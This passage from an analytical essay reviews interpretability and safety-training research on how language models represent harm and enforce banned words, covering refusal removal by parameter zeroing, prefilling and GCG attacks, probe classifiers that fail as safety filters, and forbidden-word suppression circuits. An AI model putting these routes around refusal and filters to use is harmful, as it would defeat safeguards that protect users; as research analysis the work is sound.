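Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong attacks, with little loss in most other abilities. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size had almost no effect.

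The technique worked much less well in models without safety training. Orgad and colleagues traced this difference through the training of OLMo-3-7B by testing a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage. They measured how much harmful output they could remove from each checkpoint while losing at most ten percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions. To elicit harmful output, they used prefilling, an attack that writes the opening of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. They repeated the test on the instruction-trained versions after disabling refusal.

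| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Harm removed under prefilling (%) | Harm removed with refusal also disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1 | not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7 | not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6 | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

After supervised fine-tuning, zeroing the parameters tied to harmful answers reduces harmful output mainly by making the model refuse more. When refusal is disabled, most of the harmful output remains. After preference training, zeroing the parameters removes most of the harmful output whether or not refusal is disabled. Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training first adds a refusal mechanism and later concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a small, separable set of parameters. On this account, pretraining had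 not concentrated that ability in this way.

Later checkpoints have had more training of every kind, and the researchers say that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of safety training from that of training in general. A comparison with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training without explicit safety training, helps a little. With refusal disabled, the researchers could remove only 39.7% of its harmful output. The large jump at the long-context stage is harder to explain, since it comes before any of the training that turns OLMo into an assistant.

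None of this contradicts the idea that models learn a notion of harm in pretraining, because recognising harm and producing it are different abilities. A base model has read plenty of toxic text and can write it with the same machinery it uses for everything else, but it could still represent that text as harmful. The OLMo figures measure how much harmful writing depends on separate parameters, not whether a checkpoint can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

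Orgad and colleagues zeroed the parameters that two safety-trained models use to produce harmful answers, then tested whether the models could still detect and explain harm. They supplied the start of an answer because the altered models otherwise refused to discuss the subject. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmfulness score of the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.04. The model still identified practically every harmful request, and its explanation score fell only from 4.6 to about 4.2 out of 5. But it also wrongly called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct declined a bit more on both tasks, with detection of harmful requests falling from 99% to 90% and its explanation score from 5.0 to 3.9.

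They also tried to remove the models' ability to detect harm. This worked in Qwen without much other damage, but in Llama, trivia accuracy and coherence declined along with detection. The Llama result is roughly what we would expect if its recognition of harm had grown out of its general grasp of language, as premise 1 implies, but a result from one of two models is weak evidence.

Refusal is less separate from recognizing harm than the work of Zhao and colleagues suggests. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal by zeroing parameters, Llama flagged more harmless requests as harmful and Qwen missed more harmful ones. With a more aggressive method, the reason Qwen generated for calling a request to pirate software harmful was that the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous. Arditi and colleagues had seen something similar in a single example. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-3 8B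 still accepted and rejected the same requests from a list, but the reason it generated for rejecting a question about Molotov cocktails was that the question did not call for a creative response. Fine-tuning a model to comply may leave its internal harm score unchanged, but removing refusal by editing its parameters seems to make its stated judgments and explanations of harm worse.

For premise 2, the OLMo series shows that safety training does more than attach refusal to an existing representation. The deeper change appears at the preference-training stage, and Orgad and colleagues attribute it to sustained training pressure. If they are right, some of the advantage of harm rules in finished models may come from the amount of safety training, and a developer could in principle train a model just as heavily to avoid the word "purple".

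It is unclear whether the study's pretrained Qwen models count as base models, because they behaved like safety-trained ones. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the researchers could remove 97.2% of harmful output before any instruction training, and 48% of the model's answers to harmful prompts already contained a refusal or a warning. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data included examples of safe behaviour. Recent web text presumably contains many chatbot refusals, so a recent base model may have learned about harm partly from other models' safety training. This makes little difference for enforcement, since the model has a head start either way, but it makes it harder to attribute the concept of harm to ordinary human writing.

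### Do the probes detect harm or wording?

Zhou and colleagues claim that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, largely because simple classifiers could easily sort malicious inputs from normal ones. Accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. They take this as a sign that models readily recognise harm. The high accuracy after the first layer could just as well mean that the classifier was relying on individual words, because a single layer can do little to combine words into the meaning of a sentence.

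Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this suspicion on instruction-trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained probes to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones, and accuracy on held-back prompts from the same collections was above 98%. They then tested the probes on harmful prompts from collections not used in training. The table shows the percentage of prompts the probes labelled correctly, with Alpaca as the harmless training set throughout.

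| Model | Harmful prompts in training | Same collections | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

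HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so a score of zero means the probe classified every one as harmless. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca can score very well just by telling questions from instructions, and it will then classify any harmful instruction as harmless. Probes did no better on larger models.

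Further tests support this. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases and not the model's activity, scored between 84% and 100% on the original collections. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on Llama-3.1-8B that had correctly labelled 99.5% of the AdvBench prompts were right on only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites, misclassifying most of them as malicious. Accuracy rose back to 96% when GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

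These results are a serious problem for using such a probe as a safety filter, but they are weaker evidence against premise 1. The training sets contained no harmless prompts in the style of the harmful ones, so the probes could separate the two by style without learning anything about harm. The results therefore don't show whether the model also represents harm. Testing that would require training a probe on pairs that differ only in meaning, such as matched prompts about a bomb and about bread.

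Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that the models have this information. They examined the prompts that their models had wrongly refused from XSTest, the same benchmark of harmless prompts with alarming words. Their harmfulness score, which averages over all layers at the end of the request, correctly classified 100% of these prompts as harmless in Llama-2, 78.5% in Llama-3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable because the models and the selection of prompts differ. But the score was mostly right on these prompts, where a score that reacted only to words like "kill" should have failed.

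More recent claims for probes are hard, though perhaps not impossible, to reconcile with the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) reports that linear probes detect harmful intent before a model writes anything, with an AUROC above 0.9, including on held-out data, in models of three to eight billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the ranking, so a probe can rank new prompts well and still label nearly all of them wrongly if their scores shift to one side of its cut-off. Goel and colleagues also found an AUROC of about 0.9 in the early layers, which raises the same suspicion as the early-layer result of Zhou and colleagues, that the probes may be responding to individual words.

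Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may not separate harmful from harmless requests as soon as they have read them. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in three such models. The models' internal activity for the two groups overlapped heavily just before the reasoning began and separated clearly just before the final answer. These results come from two-dimensional plots of the activity, so a probe might find an early difference that the plots hide. By the time of the answer, the model has also processed its own reasoning, which may state that the request is dangerous.

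Premise 1 still lacks a test that combines the strengths of these studies. Such a test would use a base model whose pretraining data predates chatbots, harmful and harmless prompts that differ only in meaning, and new collections of prompts for the final check. The existing results on base models come from comparing standard prompt collections, so style and topic could explain much of the difference. The experiments that best isolate harm used chat models. Together, the results most naturally suggest that models learn to represent harm during pretraining, but so far this conclusion depends on assuming that findings from chat models also apply to base models.

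## What happens inside a model that is told not to say a word?

A model has already learned a good deal about any ordinary word, and some of what it has learned looks well suited to enforcing a ban. This is a reason to doubt premise 3 of the pretrained-concept objection, the claim that a model has no starting point for an arbitrary banned word comparable to its notion of harm.

### What a model has for a word

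A language model stores an *output vector* for every token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it takes the activity that leaves its last layer, rescales it to get a vector $\mathbf{h}$, and compares $\mathbf{h}$ with each output vector $\mathbf{w}_t$. The comparison gives every token a score, called a *logit*, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_t = \mathbf{w}_t^{\top}\mathbf{h}, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

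The more $\mathbf{h}$ points along the output vector for "purple", the more likely the model is to say "purple". A ban on the word therefore has a precise target inside the model, since pushing $\mathbf{h}$ away from that vector, and from the vectors for variants such as "Purple", makes a violation less likely. The weapon rule has no such target, because no single token determines whether an answer helps someone build a bomb.

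Models also have directions that correspond to concepts. Researchers often look for these with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activity by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. They call each direction a *feature*. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which become active when the model reads certain words, from output features, which make the model produce certain words when someone turns them up. In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, features rarely scored high on both. For example, one feature was strongly active on the word "primary", but turning it up only made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". Turning up an output feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

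None of this marks a word as forbidden. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives some fairly direct evidence that the mark is missing. The researchers ran models on requests with and without an instruction to avoid a given word, and took the difference in average activity. The resulting vector pointed towards the word's own output vector, so adding it made the word more likely, whereas a vector representing a prohibition should have made it rarer. They got a working ban only by computing the vector for "include this word" and subtracting it.

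The vector for the ban seems to have represented the word but very little of the "not". By contrast, adding the refusal direction makes a chat model refuse. Chat models often obey instructions not to say a word, so some part of the model must be lowering the word's score, and the result of Stolfo and colleagues can't mean that models don't represent the "not" at all.

### The parts that hold a word back

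In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of Llama-2-chat, a model family now several generations old, that suppress a forbidden word. They told the model to complete a factual statement truthfully in one word and forbade it from saying a particular word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word might be "California", the correct answer, or "Florida", an incorrect one. Forbidding the correct answer cut the odds of the model giving it by more than a thousandfold on average. A thousandfold cut would lower a probability of 99% to about 9%.

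The final activity in a model like this is a sum of contributions from its parts. The 7-billion-parameter version has 1,057 of them. One is the initial representation of the token, 1,024 are *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 32 are *feed-forward networks*, which process each token's activity separately. To rank them, the researchers took the contribution $r_i$ of one part from a prompt that forbade the correct answer and put it into a matching prompt that forbade a different word. They then measured how much the log-odds of the correct answer changed:

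$$\text{importance of } i = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{LO}\Big(r_i^{\text{forbidden}} + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j^{\text{allowed}}\Big) - \text{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j^{\text{allowed}}\Big)\right]$$

where LO is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. A strongly negative value means that the part does a lot to suppress the word.

Swapping in the top 35 parts together, 28 attention heads and seven feed-forward networks, reproduced the full suppression. The 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions needed 36 and 34 parts. The researchers kept only facts where the ban had cut the odds of the correct answer at least a hundredfold, so these figures describe only cases where suppression worked.

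The ten most important heads gave about 20% of their attention to the forbidden word in the prompt, compared with under 1% for the other heads. They also tended to lower the score of whatever word they attended to. Their attention to the forbidden word depended little on which word it was. This matters for premise 3 because it means the model has something like a general procedure for holding back a named word, which can work as well for an arbitrary word as for any other.

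Models may learn this procedure before instruction training. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of forbidden words through "copy suppression". GPT-2 is a base model, so pretraining alone can produce at least some suppression of this kind.

Wang and colleagues, however, describe this procedure as closer to messy heuristics than to a simple algorithm, and they couldn't fully work out how even one head picks its target. One of the important heads gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another gave it 0.04%. They found that one head attended to "California" even when a different word was forbidden, and they used this to build an attack. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model completed the Golden Gate sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When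 they changed "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the figure fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely answer. A similar trick worked on the 13-billion version, but they found none for the largest model, which they had analyzed much less by hand.

The attack makes the model withhold a word it was free to say, whereas the attacks on "purple" got the models to say a word they had learned to avoid. It still shows that the suppression responds to cues that merely tend to accompany a ban. The suppression also affects words close to the forbidden one. If the model's top candidates without the ban were "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" would typically produce "Tennis". The training against "purple" spread to "violet" in a similar way, although that ban worked through a different mechanism.

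The 35 messy parts that suppress a forbidden word don't show that refusal, which a single direction controls, is a cleaner mechanism. Dozens of heads and networks could contribute to that direction, so the two numbers measure different things. A fair comparison would rank the parts that produce refusal by the same method.

### When the ban fails

Some words are harder for a model to avoid than others. Rana (2026), an independent researcher, measured this in *Semantic Gravity Wells* using one instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The current version of the paper corrects several errors in the first and reports a full rerun of the experiments.

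He collected 2,500 prompts that each call for one particular word, such as "The capital of France is ___". For each prompt he computed $P_0$, the probability that the model's answer begins with that word when nothing forbids it. He then added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in all. Violations rose from 5% of answers where $P_0$ was below 0.2 to 44% where it was 0.8 or more. The curve he fitted is

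$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

For a word the model was unlikely to say anyway ($P_0 = 0.1$), the bracket is $-2.95 + 0.276 = -2.674$ and the formula gives about 6%. For a word it was very likely to say ($P_0 = 0.9$), the bracket is $-2.95 + 2.484 = -0.466$ and the formula gives about 39%. The table compares the formula's results at the middle of each range with the rates Rana observed.

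| $P_0$ | Prompts | Observed violations (%) | Formula at the midpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4 | 17.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9 | 26.5 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9 | 38.6 |

The formula fits the data fairly well but not closely, and it misses the plateau for $P_0$ between 0.4 and 0.8, where the observed rate hardly changes. The gap in the last row is probably less serious than it looks. $P_0$ was rarely intermediate, so most prompts in that row must be near 1, where the formula gives 45%. $P_0$ poorly predicts what happens on individual prompts, since the model never said some words with a high $P_0$ and nearly always said others.

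Pretraining therefore makes an arbitrary ban harder to enforce. It gives the model no reason to avoid "Paris" and a strong tendency to say it when someone asks for the capital of France. The purple experiment was a hard test because the researchers chose questions that drew the word from untrained models almost nine times in ten. In ordinary conversation "purple" is seldom the likely next word, so the ban would have to overcome a much weaker tendency to say it.

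To see where suppression breaks down, Rana used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output vectors to the activity of earlier layers, as if the model had to answer at that point. Up to layer 21 of 28, the forbidden word had almost no probability in any condition. In layers 22 to 27 its probability rose sharply, and the successes and failures diverged. Among prompts with a high $P_0$, the word ended at 0.93 or 0.94 in both groups without the ban. With the ban, it ended at 0.22 in the successes and 0.86 in the failures, though part of this gap arises because a failure is defined as a case where the word came out. The feed-forward networks raised the word's logit in both groups but more in the failures, adding 12.4 in the last layer compared with 9.7 in the successes. Attention lowered the logit slightly less in the failures.

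Rana then reran prompts with the ban but replaced the activity in one layer with activity from the run without it. In successes, doing this in the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38. In failures, doing it in layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so on average the ban had changed the activity in this late layer in a way that made the word more likely. This supports the suspicion that naming a word can prompt a model to say it, but the ban raised the word's probability in only 27% of failures, and also in 13% of successes. In most failures, the ban lowered the probability too little or barely changed it.

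An explanation based on attention failed the same check. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes.

These results all come from one fairly small model giving one-word answers. A model writing a paragraph can rephrase to avoid a word, which is closer to what the colour rule requires.

### Telling, blocking and steering

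The game of Taboo allows that room. A player describes a target word without using any word on a forbidden list, and someone else guesses the target. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models and compared several ways of enforcing the list. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that avoided every forbidden word, every word with the same root, and the target word.

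| Method | Gemma-3-4b | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban stated | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Ban stated in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Blocking tokens in advance | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Blocking words as they appear | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
| Steering away from concept features | 55.7 | – | – |

Telling Gemma which words were banned worked well, even though a Taboo card forbids the words that a description would naturally use. For comparison, people who described cards aloud avoided the banned words 82.1% of the time by a similar standard, and people who had time to write did so 97.5% of the time, though on different cards.

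In gpt-oss-20b, letting the model reason before answering raised compliance from 72.2% to 97.4%. The share of descriptions containing a forbidden word in its exact form fell from 16% to 1%. Some of the gain may come from a setting that penalises repeated tokens, which only the reasoning runs used and which could discourage the model from repeating words on the list. Still, a gain this large is plausible for a rule that a model can check, because a model that reasons first can draft a description, compare it with the list and revise it before answering.

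The two blocking methods are forms of *constrained decoding*, which overrides the model's choice of token as it writes. The software sets the logit of a banned token to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero. Blocking in advance does this for every token that shares a stem with a forbidden word, which can block too many tokens. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", and because "per" and "la" are among the most common words in Italian, the method blocked 2,171 tokens. The other method lets the model write freely, checks each finished word, and goes back to try another token if the word is on the list. Nearly all the remaining failures came from models that revealed the target word, which neither the prompt nor the blocking ruled out.

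Constrained decoding, like a string check on a finished answer, enforces the ban from outside the model, so its success is little evidence of what the model can do by itself.

Steering had by far the worst result. For each forbidden word, Candussio and colleagues gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and noted which feature was most active. They averaged the features for all the words on a card and pushed the model's activity away from that average while it wrote. The steered model never saw the list, so the fairest comparison is with the run where no ban was stated. Steering raised compliance from 34.0% in that run to 55.7%.

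One likely reason it didn't help more is the choice of features. The researchers picked features that responded when the model *read* the word. Arad and colleagues report that such features often do little to make a model *write* it, and that steering became two to three times as effective when they dropped features with little effect on the output. Averaging can't have helped either, since pushing the model away from the average of several directions may push it only weakly away from each.

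A deeper reason is that steering acts on a concept, while the rule bans a word. Pushing a model away from the idea of snow makes "snow" less likely, but the word still has its own output vector, and a sentence about skiing can still lead to it in many ways. The same push can also remove material that the rule allows. Under steering, 44.83% of the descriptions that people judged had slipped into another language, usually English, French or Spanish. This may have inflated the compliance figure, because a banned word written in English wouldn't match the Italian list. The steered descriptions still had some value as clues. People guessed the target from 31% of them, compared with 23% of those written with the ban in the prompt and 38% of those written under constrained decoding.

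This matters for the pretrained-concept objection because a good internal representation of a concept doesn't help a model follow a rule about spelling. It is at least the right kind of representation for enforcing a harm category, which is a rule about meaning. If harm rules do turn out to hold better, this match between the rule and the way models organise information could be part of the reason. An arbitrary rule about meaning, such as a ban on discussing gardening, would then have the same advantage.

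### Does the banned word stay active?

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, and several researchers have asked whether something similar happens in language models. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes to detect 17 kinds of concept in the activity of Llama-3.1-8B in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026). They gave the model a neutral request, such as to describe an arctic environment, either alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one.

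Probes could still easily detect the banned concept in the model's activity. At layer 16, the average probe score was 0.26 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, 0.83 when it banned the concept and 0.90 when it asked for it. A true white-bear effect would make the score highest under the ban, and the researchers say they did not consistently find this. The high score under the ban is hardly surprising, since that prompt contains the words "white bear" and these probes read the activity at those words. The researchers also tried bans that only described the concept, as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Scores again fell between the other two conditions, and did so in two further models. This control removes only the name, though, because a description good enough to identify a polar bear will still bring the animal to any reader's mind.

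It isn't clear that the active concept affects what the model writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that answers written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers written with no ban, with an average similarity of 0.285 against 0.273. They interpret this as leakage, but similarity to the original concept was higher still, at 0.297, when the prompt banned something unrelated, such as flowers. Some answers under the unrelated ban named the original concept outright, which raises their average, but almost as many answers with no ban did too. Adding any prohibition seems to shift the answers a little, so the small rise can't be attributed to the banned concept.

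The claim that the bans eliminated explicit mentions also needs qualifying, because the researchers excluded answers that broke the ban. Only 375 of the 408 answers remain in that condition. If all 33 missing answers were excluded for this reason, the ban failed about 8% of the time.

Mann and colleagues report a rebound in nine open models ranging from GPT-2 Small to gpt-oss-20b. They placed up to 1,024 tokens of other text after the instruction "do not mention X" and tracked the probability of X, which was generally higher soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. Their main measure uses those longest stretches as its baseline, so it shows that the instruction's effect fades, but any recent mention of a word might produce the same curve. Mid-sized models had the largest rebounds, while gpt-oss-20b showed little or none. The researchers also switched off attention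 heads one at a time and found that about 27% promoted the forbidden word and 30% suppressed it, with the strongest of both kinds in the middle layers. Rana found the decisive changes in much later layers of his model, so the location probably varies with the model or the task.

Even if a banned concept stays active, that isn't necessarily a weakness, because a model may have to keep track of a word to avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati raise this possibility themselves. The same applies to harm rules, since a chat model's refusal to give a bomb recipe probably depends on representing the request as harmful.

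### Bans in a prompt and bans in the weights

Every ban in these studies came from a prompt or from software that interfered with the model while it ran. The purple experiment instead trained the ban into the model's parameters, which may work quite differently inside the model. A prompt that bans a word names it, which gives the suppressing heads in Llama-2-chat something to attend to. When a model trained to avoid "purple" is asked what red and blue make, the word doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model should not show the priming that Rana observed and has no mention of the word to attend to. This would change if the question itself contained the word.

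Training a model not to say "purple" might lower the score of one output vector, weaken the whole concept of the colour, or link the concept to a general tendency to avoid things. The drop in "violet" is evidence against the first possibility, but it doesn't settle which of the other two is right. Researchers could find out by comparing the activity of a purple-trained model with that of the original, and by checking whether "purple" now activates the refusal direction. If training tied the word to the same mechanism that handles harmful requests, a ban on "purple" would be a better stand-in for a harm rule than the objection implies.

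Premise 3 therefore holds only for a word's *status* as forbidden, and that gap is easy to fill. One sentence in a prompt raised Gemma's compliance on the Taboo cards above 90%, and training on a few hundred questions made the ban on "purple" hold for ordinary questions.

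## Does a stronger pretrained concept make a prohibition easier to enforce?

Premise 4 of the pretrained-concept objection is that how well a ban holds depends on how well the model learned the banned concept in pretraining. A good test keeps the prohibition the same and changes what the model learned beforehand. If premise 4 is right, a model with a stronger pretrained concept should need less training to follow the rule, follow it on more prompts, or break it less often under attack.

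Pretraining is expensive, so the few experiments of this kind use small models. No one appears to have run one for a banned word, for example by strengthening or weakening a model's concept of purple and then banning the word.

### What fine-tuning picks up first

Research on fine-tuning unrelated to safety gives some support to premise 4. Fine-tuning data usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a hundred requests about making bombs and to answer a hundred about cookery. "Refuse harmful requests" and "refuse anything that contains the word bomb" both fit all of these examples.

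Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, argue that two quantities predict which rule a model will adopt. *Extractability* is how easily a probe can read a feature from the model's activity after pretraining. *Evidence* is how consistently the fine-tuning data link that feature to the right answer. The developer in the example could add evidence for harm by including a harmless history question about bombs that the model should answer and a dangerous request in neutral words that it should refuse. Lovering and colleagues found that models needed less evidence to rely on a feature when it was more extractable, though they note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

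If harmfulness is easy to extract after pretraining, a model should learn to refuse harmful requests from few examples, as the objection implies. But the same theory predicts that a model should also learn the ban on "purple" from few examples. Lovering and colleagues use lexical identity, meaning which word is present, as their standard of easy access. They suggest that a more abstract feature may need little or no extra evidence if the model can access it as easily as that. A banned word meets this standard by definition, whereas harmfulness may or may not. Consistent with the prediction, Kim and colleagues got a perfect score on ordinary questions from about 280 training examples.

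A model can also represent a feature without tending to use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an early language model, on sentences that fit a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. RoBERTa learned to represent useful grammatical features early in pretraining, but it began to favor them over surface features only after pretraining on a lot of data. By analogy, a base model could represent harm well and still learn from the bomb examples to avoid a word. This is less of a worry for the objection now that models train on far more text than RoBERTa, though nobody seems to have tested this for harm.

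*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias in reinforcement learning.

### Adding toxic text to pretraining

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of premise 4. Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Li and colleagues suspected that this filtering leaves a model with a poor concept of toxicity, which makes toxicity harder to suppress.

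Their reasoning is geometrical. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions of activity, so the directions of different features have to overlap. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, its *entanglement* is its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left|\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{v}_j\right|$$

A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another direction or is its exact opposite. Suppose toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech. Pushing the activity ten units away from toxicity would also push it eight units away from informal speech, so steering against insults would make the model sound stiff. With low entanglement, the same push would have smaller side effects.

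Li and colleagues measured entanglement in a toy transformer with only four dimensions of activity, which they trained on artificial sequences containing twelve features. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the highest entanglement can't fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11 \times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

In practice, features with plenty of training data averaged about 0.8. When the researchers made some features rare, those features were more entangled than the rest. Adding more examples of them sharply reduced their entanglement. The researchers never measured entanglement in a real language model, so it remains only a possible explanation for their other results.

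For those, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, from scratch. Each was trained on the same amount of filtered web text, plus some text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs at each level. The models with more toxic text therefore also trained on more text overall, with totals ranging from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

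The concept of toxicity was stronger in the model pretrained with toxic text, though not by much on average. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to recognise toxic statements from ToxiGen, a benchmark about minority groups. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% toxic text than in the one with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The number of highly accurate heads grew more noticeably, which matters because the steering method uses only the best heads. Among the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the model with 4chan text and about 6 in the other.

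The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic by adding an instruction to be respectful, steering the 30 best heads away from toxicity at three strengths, or training the models further with supervised fine-tuning or DPO. They used Perspective API to score the toxicity of responses to prompts from ToxiGen and a second benchmark, Real Toxicity Prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. In each cell, the number before the arrow is for the model with no toxic text and the number after it is for the model with 10%.

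| Method | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 → 49.50 | 31.15 → 46.08 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 → 29.07 | 31.00 → 24.84 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 → 16.25 | 24.83 → 20.09 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 → 8.19 | 20.41 → 14.28 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 → 2.63 | 13.33 → 7.11 | 2.88 → 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 → 37.62 | 28.00 → 25.78 | 2.68 → 2.71 |
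| DPO | 38.86 → 27.45 | 29.67 → 13.02 | 2.71 → 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. After each treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The benefit of steering peaked at 10% toxic text and then shrank, though steered models trained on more 4chan text than that still did better than the steered clean model.

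The DPO row is the most relevant to the purple experiment, which used the same training method. DPO lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by less than three points and the other model's by 22, which supports premise 4 for ordinary prompts. Supervised fine-tuning showed hardly any difference, perhaps because its general instruction and coding data had little to do with toxicity. The DPO data were also a general collection of rated answers, so neither method is quite the same as training a model on a specific ban.

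The loss column fits the entanglement explanation less well. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.28 in the clean model and by 0.61 in the model with 10% toxic text. If toxicity had become less entangled, steering against it should have done less damage to everything else. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity rose from about 13.5 to 17.8 in the clean model and from 13.7 to 25.3 in the other.

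The same steering setting may amount to a stronger intervention in a model with a sharper toxicity direction, so it is fairer to compare the two models at a similar loss. Medium steering of the model with toxic text and strong steering of the clean one give nearly the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the model with toxic text scores much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82, where lower is better) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). The statements for the probes also came from ToxiGen, which may partly explain the advantage there.

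Premise 4 has to hold under attack, and Li and colleagues report one test of this. They ran GCG, the automated search that broke the purple ban, on 200 harmful requests from AdvBench. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the model with 10% toxic text. If we treat the results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

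$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{200} + \frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

The gap of 0.075 is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Comparing results request by request could be more precise, but Li and colleagues publish only the totals. Some attacks may also have failed because strong steering damaged the model's writing, making a usable harmful answer less likely.

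Without steering, attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the other, so there was no benefit. Neither model had learned to refuse anything, so this shows only that a concept doesn't protect a model by itself. The models trained with DPO would have been the closest comparison to the purple experiment, but the researchers didn't attack them.

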